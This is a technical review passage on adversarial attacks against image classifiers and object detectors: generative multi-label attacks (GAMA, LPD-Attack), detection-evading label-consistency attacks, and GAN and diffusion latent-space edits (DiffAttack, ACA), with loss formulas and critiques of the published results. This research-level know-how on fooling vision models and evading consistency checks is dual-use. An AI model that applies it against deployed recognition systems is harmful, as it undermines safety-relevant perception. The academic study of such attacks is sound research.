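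Attacks on multi-label classifiers existed before GAMA, but they computed each perturbation separately. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), for example, includes a photograph labelled "person" and "bottle" and two altered versions that look the same to a viewer. Aich and colleagues present GAMA as the first generative attack designed for scenes with several objects.

### How GAMA trains its generator

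GAMA uses CLIP to supply extra directions in which to push the surrogate's features. Before training, the attacker writes a set of captions, each naming two labels from the dataset, such as "a photo depicts cat and dog". With 20 labels there are 400 ordered pairs, and some describe scenes that rarely occur.

GAMA uses a co-occurrence matrix O to remove the implausible pairs. The matrix has one row and one column for each label. The entry O_ij is 1 if at least one training photograph contains both label i and label j, and 0 otherwise. GAMA keeps only the captions whose entry is 1, and CLIP's text encoder turns each into an embedding of K = 512 numbers. The matrix does not record how often a pair appears, and it limits captions to two objects. Aich and colleagues note that captions with three objects would need a three-dimensional table, which for 80 labels means 512,000 entries instead of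 6,400.

For each training photograph x, the loop then runs as follows:

1. CLIP's image encoder computes the embedding ρ_img of the clean photograph.
2. The attacker draws a random batch of captions and picks the one whose embedding has the lowest cosine similarity to ρ_img. This embedding is ρ_txt. For a photograph of a sofa and a bottle, it might come from "a photo depicts car and bicycle".
3. The generator perturbs the photograph, and a projection holds the result within the budget.
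4. The surrogate, a frozen multi-label classifier, processes both versions. Its features at one middle layer are z for the clean photograph and ẑ for the perturbed one.
5. The loss compares ẑ with z, ρ_img and ρ_txt, and the optimiser updates the generator.

The attacker needs the dataset's list of labels to write the captions, but the loop never uses the labels of individual photographs. CLIP only supplies two fixed vectors for each photograph, and the surrogate's features move in relation to them. The perturbed image does not pass through CLIP.

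The total loss, which training minimises, is L_surr + L_img + L_txt, where

L_surr = cos(z, ẑ)

L_img = −(1/K) · ‖ρ_img − ẑ‖₂²

L_txt = (1/K) · ( ‖ẑ − ρ_txt‖₂² + max(0, α − ‖ẑ − z‖₂) )

L_surr, the loss from BIA, turns the perturbed features away from the clean ones. L_img pushes the perturbed features away from CLIP's embedding of the clean photograph. L_txt pulls them towards the mismatched caption and adds a penalty if they lie closer than a margin α to the clean features. Aich and colleagues set α to 1 and normalise all the vectors before computing the losses.

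For example, suppose K = 2, the clean features are z = (1, 0), CLIP's image embedding is (0.8, 0.6) and the three candidate captions have embeddings (0.6, 0.8), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). All these vectors have length 1, so each cosine is a dot product. The captions' similarities to the image are 0.96, 0.6 and 0, and GAMA picks the last caption, so ρ_txt = (−0.6, 0.8). The table gives the losses before the perturbation has any effect and after it has rotated the features by 90°.

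| Loss | ẑ = (1, 0) | ẑ = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| L_surr | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L_img | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| L_txt | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.9 | −0.2 |

L_txt contributes most of the fall. At the start, the squared distance to the caption is 3.2 and the margin penalty is 1, so half their sum is 2.1. After the turn, the squared distance is 0.4 and the penalty is 0, because ẑ is now √2 away from z.

### How well GAMA transfers

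In the main tests, Aich and colleagues trained the generator on photographs with several objects, then attacked classifiers trained on ImageNet. The surrogate and victim therefore differ in training data, label list and type of task. The photographs came from PASCAL-VOC and, in separate tests, from MS-COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes. Aich and colleagues trained the earlier generators on the same photographs, replacing the cross-entropy in GAP and CDA with a version that sums over yes-or-no decisions. The table gives the mean accuracy of six ImageNet classifiers in per cent. Without an attack, it is 73.83%.

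| Training photographs | Surrogate | CDA | TAP | BIA | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | VGG19 | 37.68 | 37.23 | 35.75 | 19.61 |
| PASCAL-VOC | ResNet152 | 42.17 | 43.58 | 36.40 | 22.44 |
| PASCAL-VOC | DenseNet169 | 50.13 | 39.17 | 36.68 | 26.12 |
| MS-COCO | VGG19 | 36.42 | 17.10 | 24.36 | 19.83 |
| MS-COCO | ResNet152 | 49.02 | 24.45 | 24.84 | 23.19 |
| MS-COCO | DenseNet169 | 47.33 | 29.52 | 31.97 | 12.04 |

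With PASCAL-VOC, GAMA clearly leads for every surrogate. When the surrogate is VGG19, GAMA's lead over BIA comes mainly from the two ResNet and two DenseNet victims, whose mean accuracy is 51.4% under BIA and 27.8% under GAMA. Both attacks reduce the accuracy of the two VGG victims, which are similar to the surrogate, to below 5%.

Chance differences between training runs are too small to explain such a gap. Aich and colleagues trained the VGG19 version five times and tested it on PASCAL-VOC classifiers, and the standard error was below one percentage point for every victim. On PASCAL-VOC, training against all three surrogates together produced a weaker attack than training against VGG19 alone, leaving a mean score of 43.55% compared with 32.74%.

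GAMA's lead is much less consistent with MS-COCO. TAP does better when the surrogate is VGG19, the two are close when it is ResNet152, and GAMA has a large advantage only when it is DenseNet169. Attacks on MS-COCO's own multi-label classifiers follow the same pattern. With VGG19 as the surrogate, the mean scores are 17.68% under TAP and 18.54% under GAMA, but with DenseNet169 they are 26.72% and 14.26%.

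GAMA also transfers to object detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as naming it. Their performance is measured by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and here counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Four detectors trained on MS-COCO averaged 0.594 without an attack. A GAMA generator trained on PASCAL-VOC with a ResNet152 surrogate reduced the average to 0.121, compared with 0.264 for BIA, the best of the earlier attacks. The generator was trained without any feedback from a detector, so the perturbation must damage features that classifiers and detectors share. Training on MS-COCO with a VGG19 surrogate again changed the ranking of the attacks, with TAP reducing the average to 0.113 and GAMA to 0.187.

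All these comparisons test the earlier generators outside the conditions their designers tuned them for. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that TAP and BIA bring ImageNet accuracy close to 0% if the attacker trains on ImageNet. That figure probably describes victims similar to the surrogate, since Zhang and colleagues reported average accuracies well above zero for BIA across seven ImageNet classifiers. Even so, an attacker who can train on ImageNet has less reason to choose GAMA.

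In *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced PDCL-Attack, Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) compared BIA and GAMA with all generators trained on ImageNet using a VGG-16 surrogate. The mean accuracy of bird, car and aircraft classifiers was 51.07% under BIA and 48.56% under GAMA. For other ImageNet models, it was 42.93% and 40.91%. GAMA lowered accuracy more than BIA in both tests, but by two or three percentage points, compared with 10 to 16 in the PASCAL-VOC tests.

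### Whether the captions' meaning matters

Aich and colleagues attribute GAMA's results to the knowledge in CLIP. They say that the captions encode relations between objects, and that CLIP's very large training set makes its embeddings more general than the surrogate's features. This could explain the results in the table, but there could also be simpler explanations.

The main difficulty is that the losses measure distances between vectors from two different networks. GAMA takes its features from whichever surrogate layer outputs 512 numbers, to match the length of CLIP's embedding. Vectors of equal length can be subtracted, but the surrogate had no part in the training that aligned CLIP's two encoders, so the tenth number in its feature vector has no particular relation to the tenth number in CLIP's. Moving ẑ towards the embedding of "car and bicycle" therefore need not make the surrogate's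 features resemble those of a car and a bicycle. It may just move them far from where they started, in a direction that varies with the photograph.

The formulas give a second reason for doubt, because L_img and L_txt are divided by K, while L_surr is not. In the example with K = 2, the two CLIP terms account for 2.1 of the total fall of 3.1. With the same distances and K = 512, they would account for about 0.008 of a fall of 1.008, or less than 1%. If the training code follows the printed formulas and normalises every vector to length 1, nearly all of the generator's training signal comes from L_surr. GAMA would then be close to BIA with a different layer, and the choice of layer might explain much of the difference in their results. Aich and colleagues themselves blame BIA's and TAP's poor results on layers chosen for ImageNet that did not suit the new training photographs.

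GAMA's ablation experiment does not resolve this. It adds the loss terms one at a time, starting with L_img, then L_txt and finally L_surr, and the attack becomes stronger at each step. But it does not include L_surr alone at GAMA's own layer, which would isolate CLIP's contribution. The first step is also hard to interpret. When L_img is the only term, the small factor 1/K matters little because the optimiser adjusts its step size to the scale of the gradient.

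Another experiment replaced the usual CLIP model, ViT-B/16, with ViT-B/32. ViT-B/16 divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, while ViT-B/32 uses larger patches but has the same output length and kind of training. If the captions' meaning were responsible for the transfer, the two models should give similar results. But with ViT-B/32 the six ImageNet classifiers kept a mean accuracy of 34.2%, close to BIA's 35.75% and far from the 19.6% with ViT-B/16. The experiment is not entirely reliable, because the rows of the table may not all share one surrogate. Aich and colleagues name ResNet152, but the row for ViT-B/16 repeats the main results for VGG19 almost exactly.

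A direct test would replace the least similar caption with a random one, or with a random vector of the same length, and leave everything else unchanged. If the attack transferred equally well, the captions' meaning could not be the cause. Aich and colleagues did not run this control. The closest experiment is by Yang and colleagues, who replaced the style word in PDCL-Attack's prompt, "a … style of a [class]", with a random vector. Mean accuracy on the bird, car and aircraft classifiers was 47.81%, compared with 46.14% for "photo" and 47.70% for "sketch". The style word evidently matters little, but the prompts kept the correct class names, so the experiment does not test whether the class names matter.

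Yang and colleagues make a similar criticism of GAMA's loss. They argue that features from models with different architectures and training can conflict and hinder optimisation, and that matching their lengths forces the attacker to use a particular layer. PDCL-Attack separates the two spaces. One term compares the surrogate's clean and perturbed features, as in BIA. The other passes the perturbed photograph through CLIP's image encoder and compares the result with CLIP's text embeddings, so that both sides of the comparison come from networks trained together:

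L_PDCL = ‖φ′ − τ′‖₂² + max(0, α − ‖φ′ − τ‖₂)²

Here φ′ is CLIP's embedding of the perturbed image, τ is the text embedding of its correct label and τ′ is that of a dissimilar label. The gradient now passes through CLIP, so the generator learns which pixel changes alter CLIP's embedding of the image.

With an ordinary prompt, this change lowered mean accuracy on the bird, car and aircraft classifiers to 46.69%, from 48.56% with GAMA. Learning the wording of the prompt from data lowered it further, to 43.91%. Three training runs differed by less than one percentage point, so the improvement is probably real. It supports the view that CLIP's knowledge can help an attack if the loss compares like with like. However, training takes about 33 hours, compared with 12 for BIA, and requires a correct label for every training photograph.

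PDCL-Attack improves GAMA's use of CLIP, but it doesn't address images with several objects, because it trains on ImageNet and uses one class name per caption. AnyAttack, the 2025 attack on vision-language models, also avoids the mismatch because it compares two embeddings from the same image encoder. Neither attack uses a co-occurrence matrix.

### Contrasting patches in LPD-Attack

LPD-Attack, introduced in *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks* (Aich, Li and colleagues, 2022), takes its signal from the photograph itself instead of from CLIP. It is based on the observation that different parts of a crowded scene produce different features. For example, the features at a person's head differ from those at a bicycle's tyre. If the perturbed features at the head look more like features from other parts of the scene, the classifier should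 fail to recognise the person.

A middle layer of a convolutional network outputs a grid of feature vectors, each computed from one region, or patch, of the image. The local patch contrastive loss compares these vectors in five steps:

1. The surrogate processes the clean photograph and the perturbed one, and the attacker stores both grids for several middle layers.
2. In the perturbed grid, the attacker selects one position. Its vector is the query, η_q.
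3. The vector at the same position in the clean grid is the negative, η₋.
4. Vectors from R other positions in the clean grid are the positives, η₊.
5. The loss compares the query's similarity to the negative with its similarity to the positives, where the similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by τ = 0.07.

For one layer, the loss is

L_LPCL = −log( exp(sim(η_q, η₋)) / [ exp(sim(η_q, η₋)) + Σ exp(sim(η_q, η₊)) ] )

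and the full version averages this over the chosen layers. The fraction is the probability that a simple classifier would assign to the correct position if it had to guess where in the clean image the query came from. Training maximises the loss, so it rewards the generator for making that guess wrong. The names "positive" and "negative" run opposite to their usual sense in contrastive learning, because the attacker wants the matching position to look unfamiliar.

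For example, suppose the query's dot product is 0.9 with its own clean patch, the positive, and 0.2 with one other patch. Dividing the difference of 0.7 by τ = 0.07 gives 10, so the probability of the correct position is 99.995% and the loss is almost zero. If the perturbation changes the dot products to 0.3 and 0.6, the probability falls to about 1.4% and the loss rises to 4.3. The small value of τ makes the loss very sensitive to which patch matches best.

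A second term, L_G, is the mean squared difference between the whole clean and perturbed grids, much like TAP's loss but averaged over several layers. In an ablation, the attack was strongest with both terms. It also worked best with four layers and with 256 positives, though the main experiments use 128 positives to save time. Because the attack uses a group of layers, the attacker doesn't have to search for a single good layer, as TAP requires.

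The method needs no outlines or labels for the objects, since the grid gives the positions of the patches. Aich and colleagues point out that the loss requires only patches with different features, not several objects, and that a motorcycle's engine and tyre already differ enough. They argue that crowded scenes supply more variety. Testing this argument would require training with the same loss on photographs of single objects and comparing the results.

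They evaluate the attack in four settings of increasing difficulty:

- **Setting 1:** the victim is the surrogate itself.
- **Setting 2:** the victim is another multi-label classifier trained on the same dataset.
- **Setting 3:** the victim is a multi-label classifier trained on another dataset.
- **Setting 4:** the victim has a different architecture, dataset and task, such as assigning a single label to an ImageNet photograph.

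The table compares mean accuracy, in per cent, for LPD-Attack and TAP, which the LPD-Attack experiments list as "TDA". The small-image and fine-grained datasets are the ones used in the BIA tests. The first three rows show averages over three surrogates. The figures for setting 4 match the separate results for one surrogate, which is ResNet152 for generators trained on PASCAL-VOC and DenseNet169 for those trained on MS-COCO.

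| Setting | TAP, trained on VOC | LPD-Attack, trained on VOC | TAP, trained on COCO | LPD-Attack, trained on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.73 | 52.69 | 34.31 | 34.91 |
| 2 | 55.32 | 54.37 | 37.08 | 36.97 |
| 3 | 39.79 | 38.69 | 51.84 | 52.06 |
| 4, small images | 83.13 | 70.72 | 70.40 | 65.53 |
| 4, fine-grained | 88.61 | 73.72 | 74.88 | 63.39 |
| 4, ImageNet | 69.91 | 45.12 | 42.37 | 27.51 |

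In the first three settings, TAP and LPD-Attack differ by about one percentage point or less, and TAP does better in two of the six comparisons. LPD-Attack has a large lead only in setting 4. Aich and colleagues conclude that the earlier attacks overfit their training data, while patch comparisons produce perturbations that transfer to new tasks.

That conclusion depends on TAP being a fair baseline, and the GAMA experiments cast doubt on this. With PASCAL-VOC photographs, a ResNet152 surrogate and a budget of 10, TAP leaves the six ImageNet classifiers at 69.91% in the LPD-Attack experiments but at 43.58% in the GAMA experiments. LPD-Attack's 45.12% is slightly worse than the second TAP figure and twice GAMA's 22.44%. With MS-COCO and DenseNet169, LPD-Attack's 27.51% would still beat TAP's 29.52% from the GAMA experiments, but by two percentage points instead of 15. Five researchers worked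 on both attacks, but the two sets of experiments differ in batch size and number of training rounds, and perhaps in other details that affect TAP. The size of LPD-Attack's advantage will remain uncertain until someone trains all three attacks under the same conditions.

LPD-Attack also has a targeted version, but there is little evidence for it. Aich and colleagues tried to make a DenseNet169 surrogate label every image "person", with a budget of 16. LPD-Attack scored 35.00%, compared with 34.86% for CDA and 34.58% for GAP. For this version, they minimise the total loss, including the patch term. As the formula is printed, this would encourage each patch to keep matching its clean version, which seems to work against the attack.

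### Checking whether the labels make sense together

When a classifier assigns several labels to an image, a defender can use a context-consistency check to flag suspicious combinations. For example, an aeroplane and a sofa in one photograph are suspicious if no training photograph contained both, whatever the pixels look like. The check works on the classifier's output, so it can run alongside defences that clean the image first.

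Aich and colleagues test GAMA against a check based on the same co-occurrence matrix O that filters its captions. They perturb all the test photographs, record which pairs of labels the victim now reports together, and collect these pairs in a new matrix. The precision p is the share of the new pairs that O also allows. They combine it with the misclassification rate m, which is 1 minus the accuracy, in a "context score":

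context score = 2pm / (p + m)

This is the harmonic mean, which is high only if both quantities are high. An attack with p = 0.90 and m = 0.94 scores 0.92, and one with p = 0.95 and m = 0.80 scores 0.87. In white-box attacks, GAMA had the highest average score across the three surrogates of the five generators, on both PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO. Aich and colleagues therefore describe GAMA as the best undetected attack.

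The score is weak evidence for that claim, because the second attack in the example produces more plausible pairs than the first but scores lower. In the same white-box tests, mean accuracy on PASCAL-VOC was 23.8% under GAMA and 39.4% under BIA, and on MS-COCO it was 11.8% and 13.2%. GAMA would therefore have the higher context score even if the two attacks produced plausible pairs equally often. The precision p also counts each kind of pair only once, so a forbidden pair lowers it equally whether it appears in one image or in hundreds. It therefore does not give the share of attacked images that would set off an alarm. If an attack leaves an image with only one label, there is no pair to check.

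Mahmood and Elhamifar measure detection image by image, using a different kind of consistency: whether the labels fit a knowledge graph. The graph is a hierarchy of labels built from the lexical database WordNet, in which "wheeled vehicle" is a parent of "bicycle". A parent label may be on only if at least one of its children is on. If a photograph contains a bicycle and no other vehicle, an attack that turns off "bicycle" but leaves "wheeled vehicle" on breaks this rule. The defender can check either the labels near a suspected target or the whole graph, and the whole-graph check is harder for an attacker to satisfy.

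The first two attacks tested are simple and use PGD on one image at a time. One changes the chosen labels and ignores the other labels, while the second also tries to keep the others fixed. The consistency check detects both attacks. Keeping the other labels fixed can itself cause the inconsistency, because the parent labels have to change along with the target.

Their own attack first works out which other labels must change. When it turns off a label, it also turns off each of that label's children, unless another active parent supports the child. It then moves up the graph and turns off each parent, unless another child keeps that parent active. For example, if the attack turns off "bicycle" in a photograph that also contains a car, "wheeled vehicle" can stay on because of the car. PGD then searches for a perturbation that changes all the selected labels and preserves the others. In tests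 on PASCAL-VOC and NUS-WIDE (80 labels, or 116 with the added parents), this attack produced consistent answers and escaped the check much more successfully than the simple attacks.

GAMA has no comparable mechanism. Its co-occurrence matrix keeps implausible captions out of training, but its loss does not specify which labels the victim model should output. Whether a plausible caption produces plausible labels depends on the link between CLIP's embeddings and the surrogate's features, which is doubtful. An image-by-image attack can specify the required labels in its loss and choose them to suit the objects in each photograph.

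Cai and colleagues also attack scenes one image at a time, in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2021) and *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022). Both attacks target object detectors, and the second targets those that use the relationships between objects in a scene. "Zero-query" means that the attacker does not probe the target detector before submitting the altered image. Aich and colleagues criticise the speed and transfer of image-by-image attacks, including these two. However, the GAMA experiments do not test that criticism against Cai and colleagues' attacks, because all the baselines are generators.

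## Editing a real image through the latent space of a pretrained model

GAMA, LPD-Attack and the generators before them all add bounded noise to a photograph's pixels. An attacker can instead edit the photograph's code in the latent space of an image generator. The attacker must first find a code that reproduces the photograph, then change that code enough to fool a classifier without changing what the photograph shows.

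### Searching near a photograph in a GAN's latent space

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted misleading images that resemble the inputs a classifier meets in ordinary use. They used a GAN, whose generator G turns a code z into an image. A GAN has no network for the opposite direction, so they trained a second one, the inverter I, to minimise

average of ‖G(I(x)) − x‖ over real images x, plus average of ‖z − I(G(z))‖ over random codes z

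The first term is small if an image survives the trip to its code and back. The second is small if the inverter recovers the code behind a generated image, which keeps its outputs among the codes that G learned to decode. The attack then looks for the nearest code that changes the classifier's answer:

minimise ‖z̃ − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x)

This resembles the original problem of Szegedy and colleagues, except that it measures distance between codes instead of pixels. The search draws 5,000 random codes close to I(x), decodes them and runs the classifier on the results. If no label changes, it widens the range by 0.01 and repeats. Otherwise it keeps the closest code that changed the label. If the nearest error is at a distance of 1, this takes 100 rounds and half a million queries. A second version, which starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, was about four times faster.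 Both versions use only the predicted label, so they also work on classifiers without gradients, such as a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees.

On MNIST, the search changed digits in ways that a person writing them might. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made a small neural network classify it as a 3. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell churches from towers in 64 × 64 pixel photographs. To change the classifier's label from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower.

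The last of these edits shows a weakness of the method, since the new label may be correct for a picture that has gained a tower. The classifier was also right on only 71.3% of test images in a task with two equally common classes, so many photographs were probably close to being misclassified before the attack. The condition f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x) compares the label of a decoded image with that of the original photograph, so if the inverter's copy is poor enough to change the label by itself, the attack succeeds at a distance of zero.

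According to *AdvDiff* (2023), small changes to a GAN's latent code can produce entirely different content, and *AdvDiffuser* (2023) describes the resulting images as low-quality and unnatural. Researchers still work with GAN codes, but not always to edit photographs. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolves a population of codes for a GAN that generates images of a requested class, so its images are synthetic rather than edits of real ones.

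### Converting a photograph to a noisy latent

An attacker using a latent diffusion model can alter either the encoder's clean grid, z₀, or a noisier version of it. Most attacks alter a noisy version, because the later denoising steps tend to remove changes that look unnatural.

During training, the noisy grid at step t is

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. With the network's estimate of this noise, written ε_θ(z_t), we can rearrange the equation to predict the clean grid:

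ẑ₀ = ( z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(z_t) ) / √ᾱ_t

DDIM, a widely used method of sampling from diffusion models, generates an image by making this prediction and then adding back slightly less noise:

z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · ẑ₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε_θ(z_t)

For example, suppose one entry of the grid is 1.0, √ᾱ_t is 0.8 and the network estimates the noise as 0.5. The predicted clean value is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.875. If √ᾱ_{t−1} is 0.9, the next value is 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.436 × 0.5, or about 1.01.

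No step involves chance, so the same noisy grid always produces the same image. This lets the attacker run the process backwards, which is called DDIM inversion. The attacker starts from the photograph's clean grid and applies the same formula with t + 1 in place of t − 1, so that each step adds the estimated noise instead of removing it. Ordinary denoising of the resulting noisy grid, or latent, should return the photograph.

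The return is only approximate. Undoing a step exactly requires the network's noise estimate at z_{t+1}, but the attacker doesn't know z_{t+1} yet and has to use the estimate at z_t instead. The two estimates are close if the steps are small, but the errors add up over the steps.

An attacker who goes further back, to a noisier latent, can change more of the image but may get back a different scene. The formula for ẑ₀ multiplies the network's noise estimate by √(1 − ᾱ_t) / √ᾱ_t. Near the start of generation, when √ᾱ_t is 0.1, the multiplier is about 10, so a change of 0.1 in the noise estimate moves the predicted clean value by about 1. Near the end, when √ᾱ_t is 0.98, the multiplier is about 0.2 and the same change moves the prediction by 0.02. The early steps therefore settle the layout of the picture, and the late steps add detail to it.

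### How DiffAttack edits a photograph

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced DiffAttack, which uses Stable Diffusion and a surrogate classifier, both frozen. The procedure for one photograph is:

1. The encoder converts the photograph to a grid, and DDIM inversion adds noise to it for 5 of the sampler's 20 steps. The result is the latent z_t.
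2. The attacker sets the text prompt to the name of the photograph's category, such as "robin". The surrogate's own prediction can replace the correct label. A short optimisation adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt, which the sampler also uses, so that denoising returns a good copy of the photograph.
3. The diffusion model denoises z_t for 5 steps, and the decoder turns the result into an image x′.
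4. The surrogate classifies x′, and the attacker computes three losses.
5. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the classifier, the decoder and all 5 denoising steps to z_t, and an optimiser adjusts z_t.

The attacker repeats the last three steps 30 times and keeps the final image. The total loss to minimise is

L = 10 · L_attack + 10,000 · L_transfer + 100 · L_structure

L_attack is the surrogate's negative cross-entropy on the correct label, so lowering it makes the surrogate less likely to predict that label. The other two losses are computed from the diffusion model's attention maps.

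A cross-attention map records how strongly each position in the grid draws on a word of the prompt. With the prompt "robin", the values are high on the bird and low elsewhere. L_transfer is the variance of this map, averaged over the denoising steps, and minimising it spreads the attention evenly over the picture. For example, four positions with the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.12, which falls to zero if all four values are 0.3. Chen and colleagues treat the diffusion model as a second, implicit surrogate. They reason that a diffusion model that links words to regions can partly recognise objects, so an image that disrupts this link should also mislead other recognisers.

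A self-attention map records how strongly each position draws on every other position. Two points on the same wing, for example, are usually closely linked. These links describe the structure of a picture without fixing its colours or textures. The attacker keeps an unaltered copy of the latent, and L_structure is the squared difference between its self-attention maps and those of the altered latent.

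### DiffAttack's results

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs in ImageNet's categories and tested the results on eleven classifiers: five convolutional networks, four transformers (which are built on attention layers) and two MLPs (a simpler design). They compared DiffAttack with pixel-level attacks, which were ten-step versions of FGSM with a budget of 16 and additions such as momentum or random changes to the input. The table shows the strongest pixel-level attack for each surrogate. Accuracy is the mean percentage over the ten classifiers other than the surrogate. Without an attack, the mean over all eleven was 89.4%. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much the attacked images, as a set, differ from ImageNet's validation photographs. Lower is better, and the unattacked images scored 57.8.

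| Surrogate | Best pixel-level attack | Accuracy, pixel-level | Accuracy, DiffAttack | FID, pixel-level | FID, DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | S²I-FGSM | 40.9 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 62.6 |
| VGG-19 | S²I-FGSM | 49.0 | 38.2 | 82.9 | 63.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | MI-FGSM | 49.9 | 40.5 | 76.4 | 62.9 |
| Inception-v3 | PI-FGSM | 58.4 | 65.4 | 92.5 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt | S²I-FGSM | 20.5 | 22.2 | 99.4 | 73.3 |
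| Swin-B | PI-FGSM | 40.6 | 38.8 | 89.7 | 65.5 |
| ViT-B | S²I-FGSM | 32.4 | 32.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| DeiT-B | S²I-FGSM | 25.7 | 31.2 | 75.8 | 67.6 |
| Mixer-B | PI-FGSM | 47.3 | 46.8 | 85.5 | 64.2 |

DiffAttack transfers better than its strongest pixel-level rival for six of the nine surrogates, but its lead is large only with VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2, and it is clearly behind with Inception-v3 and DeiT-B. Its advantage in FID is more consistent, but FID compares whole collections of images and does not test whether an image still resembles its own original. LPIPS tests this by comparing the features that a pretrained network computes for the two images. DiffAttack's LPIPS scores ranged from 0.126 to 0.154, and S²I-FGSM's from 0.114 to 0.177. DiffAttack had the lower, better score for eight of the nine surrogates, but this advantage is smaller than its advantage in FID.

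The averages also hide that the stronger attack depends on the type of victim. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, S²I-FGSM reduced the mean accuracy of three older convolutional networks (VGG-19, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) to 11.5%, while DiffAttack reduced it to 26.1%. On the four transformers, mean accuracy was 60.2% under S²I-FGSM and 46.8% under DiffAttack. Trained perturbation generators follow the same pattern. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and a budget of 10, BIA with random normalisation reduced MobileNet-v2 to 5.8% accuracy, compared with 19.4% for DiffAttack. The transformers kept 77.0% accuracy under BIA and 47.7% under DiffAttack. Latent-space edits therefore seem most useful when the victim is built differently from the surrogate.

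In the white-box case, DiffAttack is weaker than optimising pixels. The surrogates still classified between 1.8% and 16.6% of its images correctly, while pixel-level attacks usually reduced their accuracy to zero. DiffAttack is also weak when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the other classifiers gave the chosen label to only 0.1% of images. A learning rate ten times higher raised this to 3.7%, but the FID rose to 147.2. The pixel-level attacks succeeded on at most 0.6% of images in this task.

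Pixel-level attacks can also combine methods. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, S²I-FGSM with momentum and random resizing reduced mean accuracy to 26.2%, well below DiffAttack's 38.2%, but its FID was 104.5. When Chen and colleagues removed DiffAttack's measures for preserving structure, accuracy fell to 25.5%, with an FID of 96.2. The two approaches are therefore about equally strong at a similar level of distortion, and DiffAttack's ranking depends largely on how much visible change one allows.

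Further tests on 1,000 photographs of birds and 1,000 of cars gave mixed results. DiffAttack was the strongest attack with two of the three surrogate models on cars, but with only one on birds. With SENet154 as the surrogate, it reduced the bird classifiers' accuracy to 52.6%, compared with 15.5% for NCF, an unrestricted attack that recolours the photograph. This may overstate NCF's strength, because colour helps to define a bird species and a recoloured bird may no longer match its label.

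### Where DiffAttack's strength comes from

Ablations with Inception-v3 as the surrogate separate the effects of the diffusion model, the prompt and the cross-attention loss. The first version in the table applies the same number of updates directly to the pixels, with a perturbation budget of 16.

| Version of the attack | Mean accuracy of the other ten classifiers |
|---|---|
| Pixels, no diffusion model | 74.5 |
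| Latent, no prompt or cross-attention loss | 70.0 |
| Latent and prompt | 66.5 |
| Latent, prompt and cross-attention loss | 65.4 |

Most of the gain comes from working through the diffusion model and giving it a prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest that the denoising steps remove fine noise that fits only the surrogate, and that the prompt directs the changes towards the object. The cross-attention loss, which treats the diffusion model as an implicit second surrogate, adds only 1.1 percentage points. The plain pixel-level version is also a weak baseline. From the same surrogate, MI-FGSM and PI-FGSM left accuracy at only 60.6% and 58.4%, so better optimisation in pixel space helped more here than moving to the latent space.

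Experiments on image quality confirm that most of the likeness comes from starting the attack at a latent that already fixes the layout. With 10 inverted steps and no structure loss, the FID was 97.9. Halving the number of steps reduced it to 66.7. Adding the self-attention loss then lowered it to 63.5, and correcting the initial reconstruction lowered it to 62.3.

Two other changes made the images look more natural but weakened transfer. Altering the prompt's embedding instead of the latent fooled Inception-v3 just as often, but left the other classifiers with an accuracy of 80.1% instead of 65.4%. Confining the changes to the object, with a mask made from the cross-attention map, left them with an accuracy between 73.3% and 76.5%. The second result suggests that classifiers also use the background, and that leaving it unchanged weakens an attack.

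### ACA and larger changes of content

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, allow much larger edits. Their Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) also works through Stable Diffusion, but it inverts the photograph all the way to the noisiest latent, z_T, and can change shape, texture and colour. The researchers justify this freedom by arguing that natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and that a generative model trained on millions of photographs approximates that part. An attack that stays within it should produce realistic pictures. Classifiers also learn from natural images, so several of them may share the errors found there.

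Inverting so far makes small errors costly, and the way in which Stable Diffusion uses its prompt enlarges them. At each step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt C and once with an empty prompt ∅. The sampler combines the two estimates:

ε̃ = w · ε_θ(z_t, C) + (1 − w) · ε_θ(z_t, ∅)

This is classifier-free guidance. At the usual scale, w = 7.5, it amplifies both the difference that the prompt makes and any error in the prompted estimate. An error of 0.01 becomes 0.075 in the combined estimate, and the next step starts from the result.

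ACA avoids most of this with a technique called null-text optimisation, which DiffAttack uses as well. An image-captioning model first writes the prompt. The attacker then inverts the photograph with w = 1, so that nothing is exaggerated, and stores the whole sequence of latents from z₀* to z_T*. Next, the attacker denoises from z_T* with w = 7.5 and adjusts the empty prompt's embedding at each step to minimise

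‖z*_{t−1} − z_{t−1}(z̄_t, C, ∅_t)‖²

where z̄_t is the latent reached so far and ∅_t is the adjusted embedding. This pulls the guided path back towards the stored one, one step at a time. After this preparation, the attacker changes the latent to raise the surrogate's loss.

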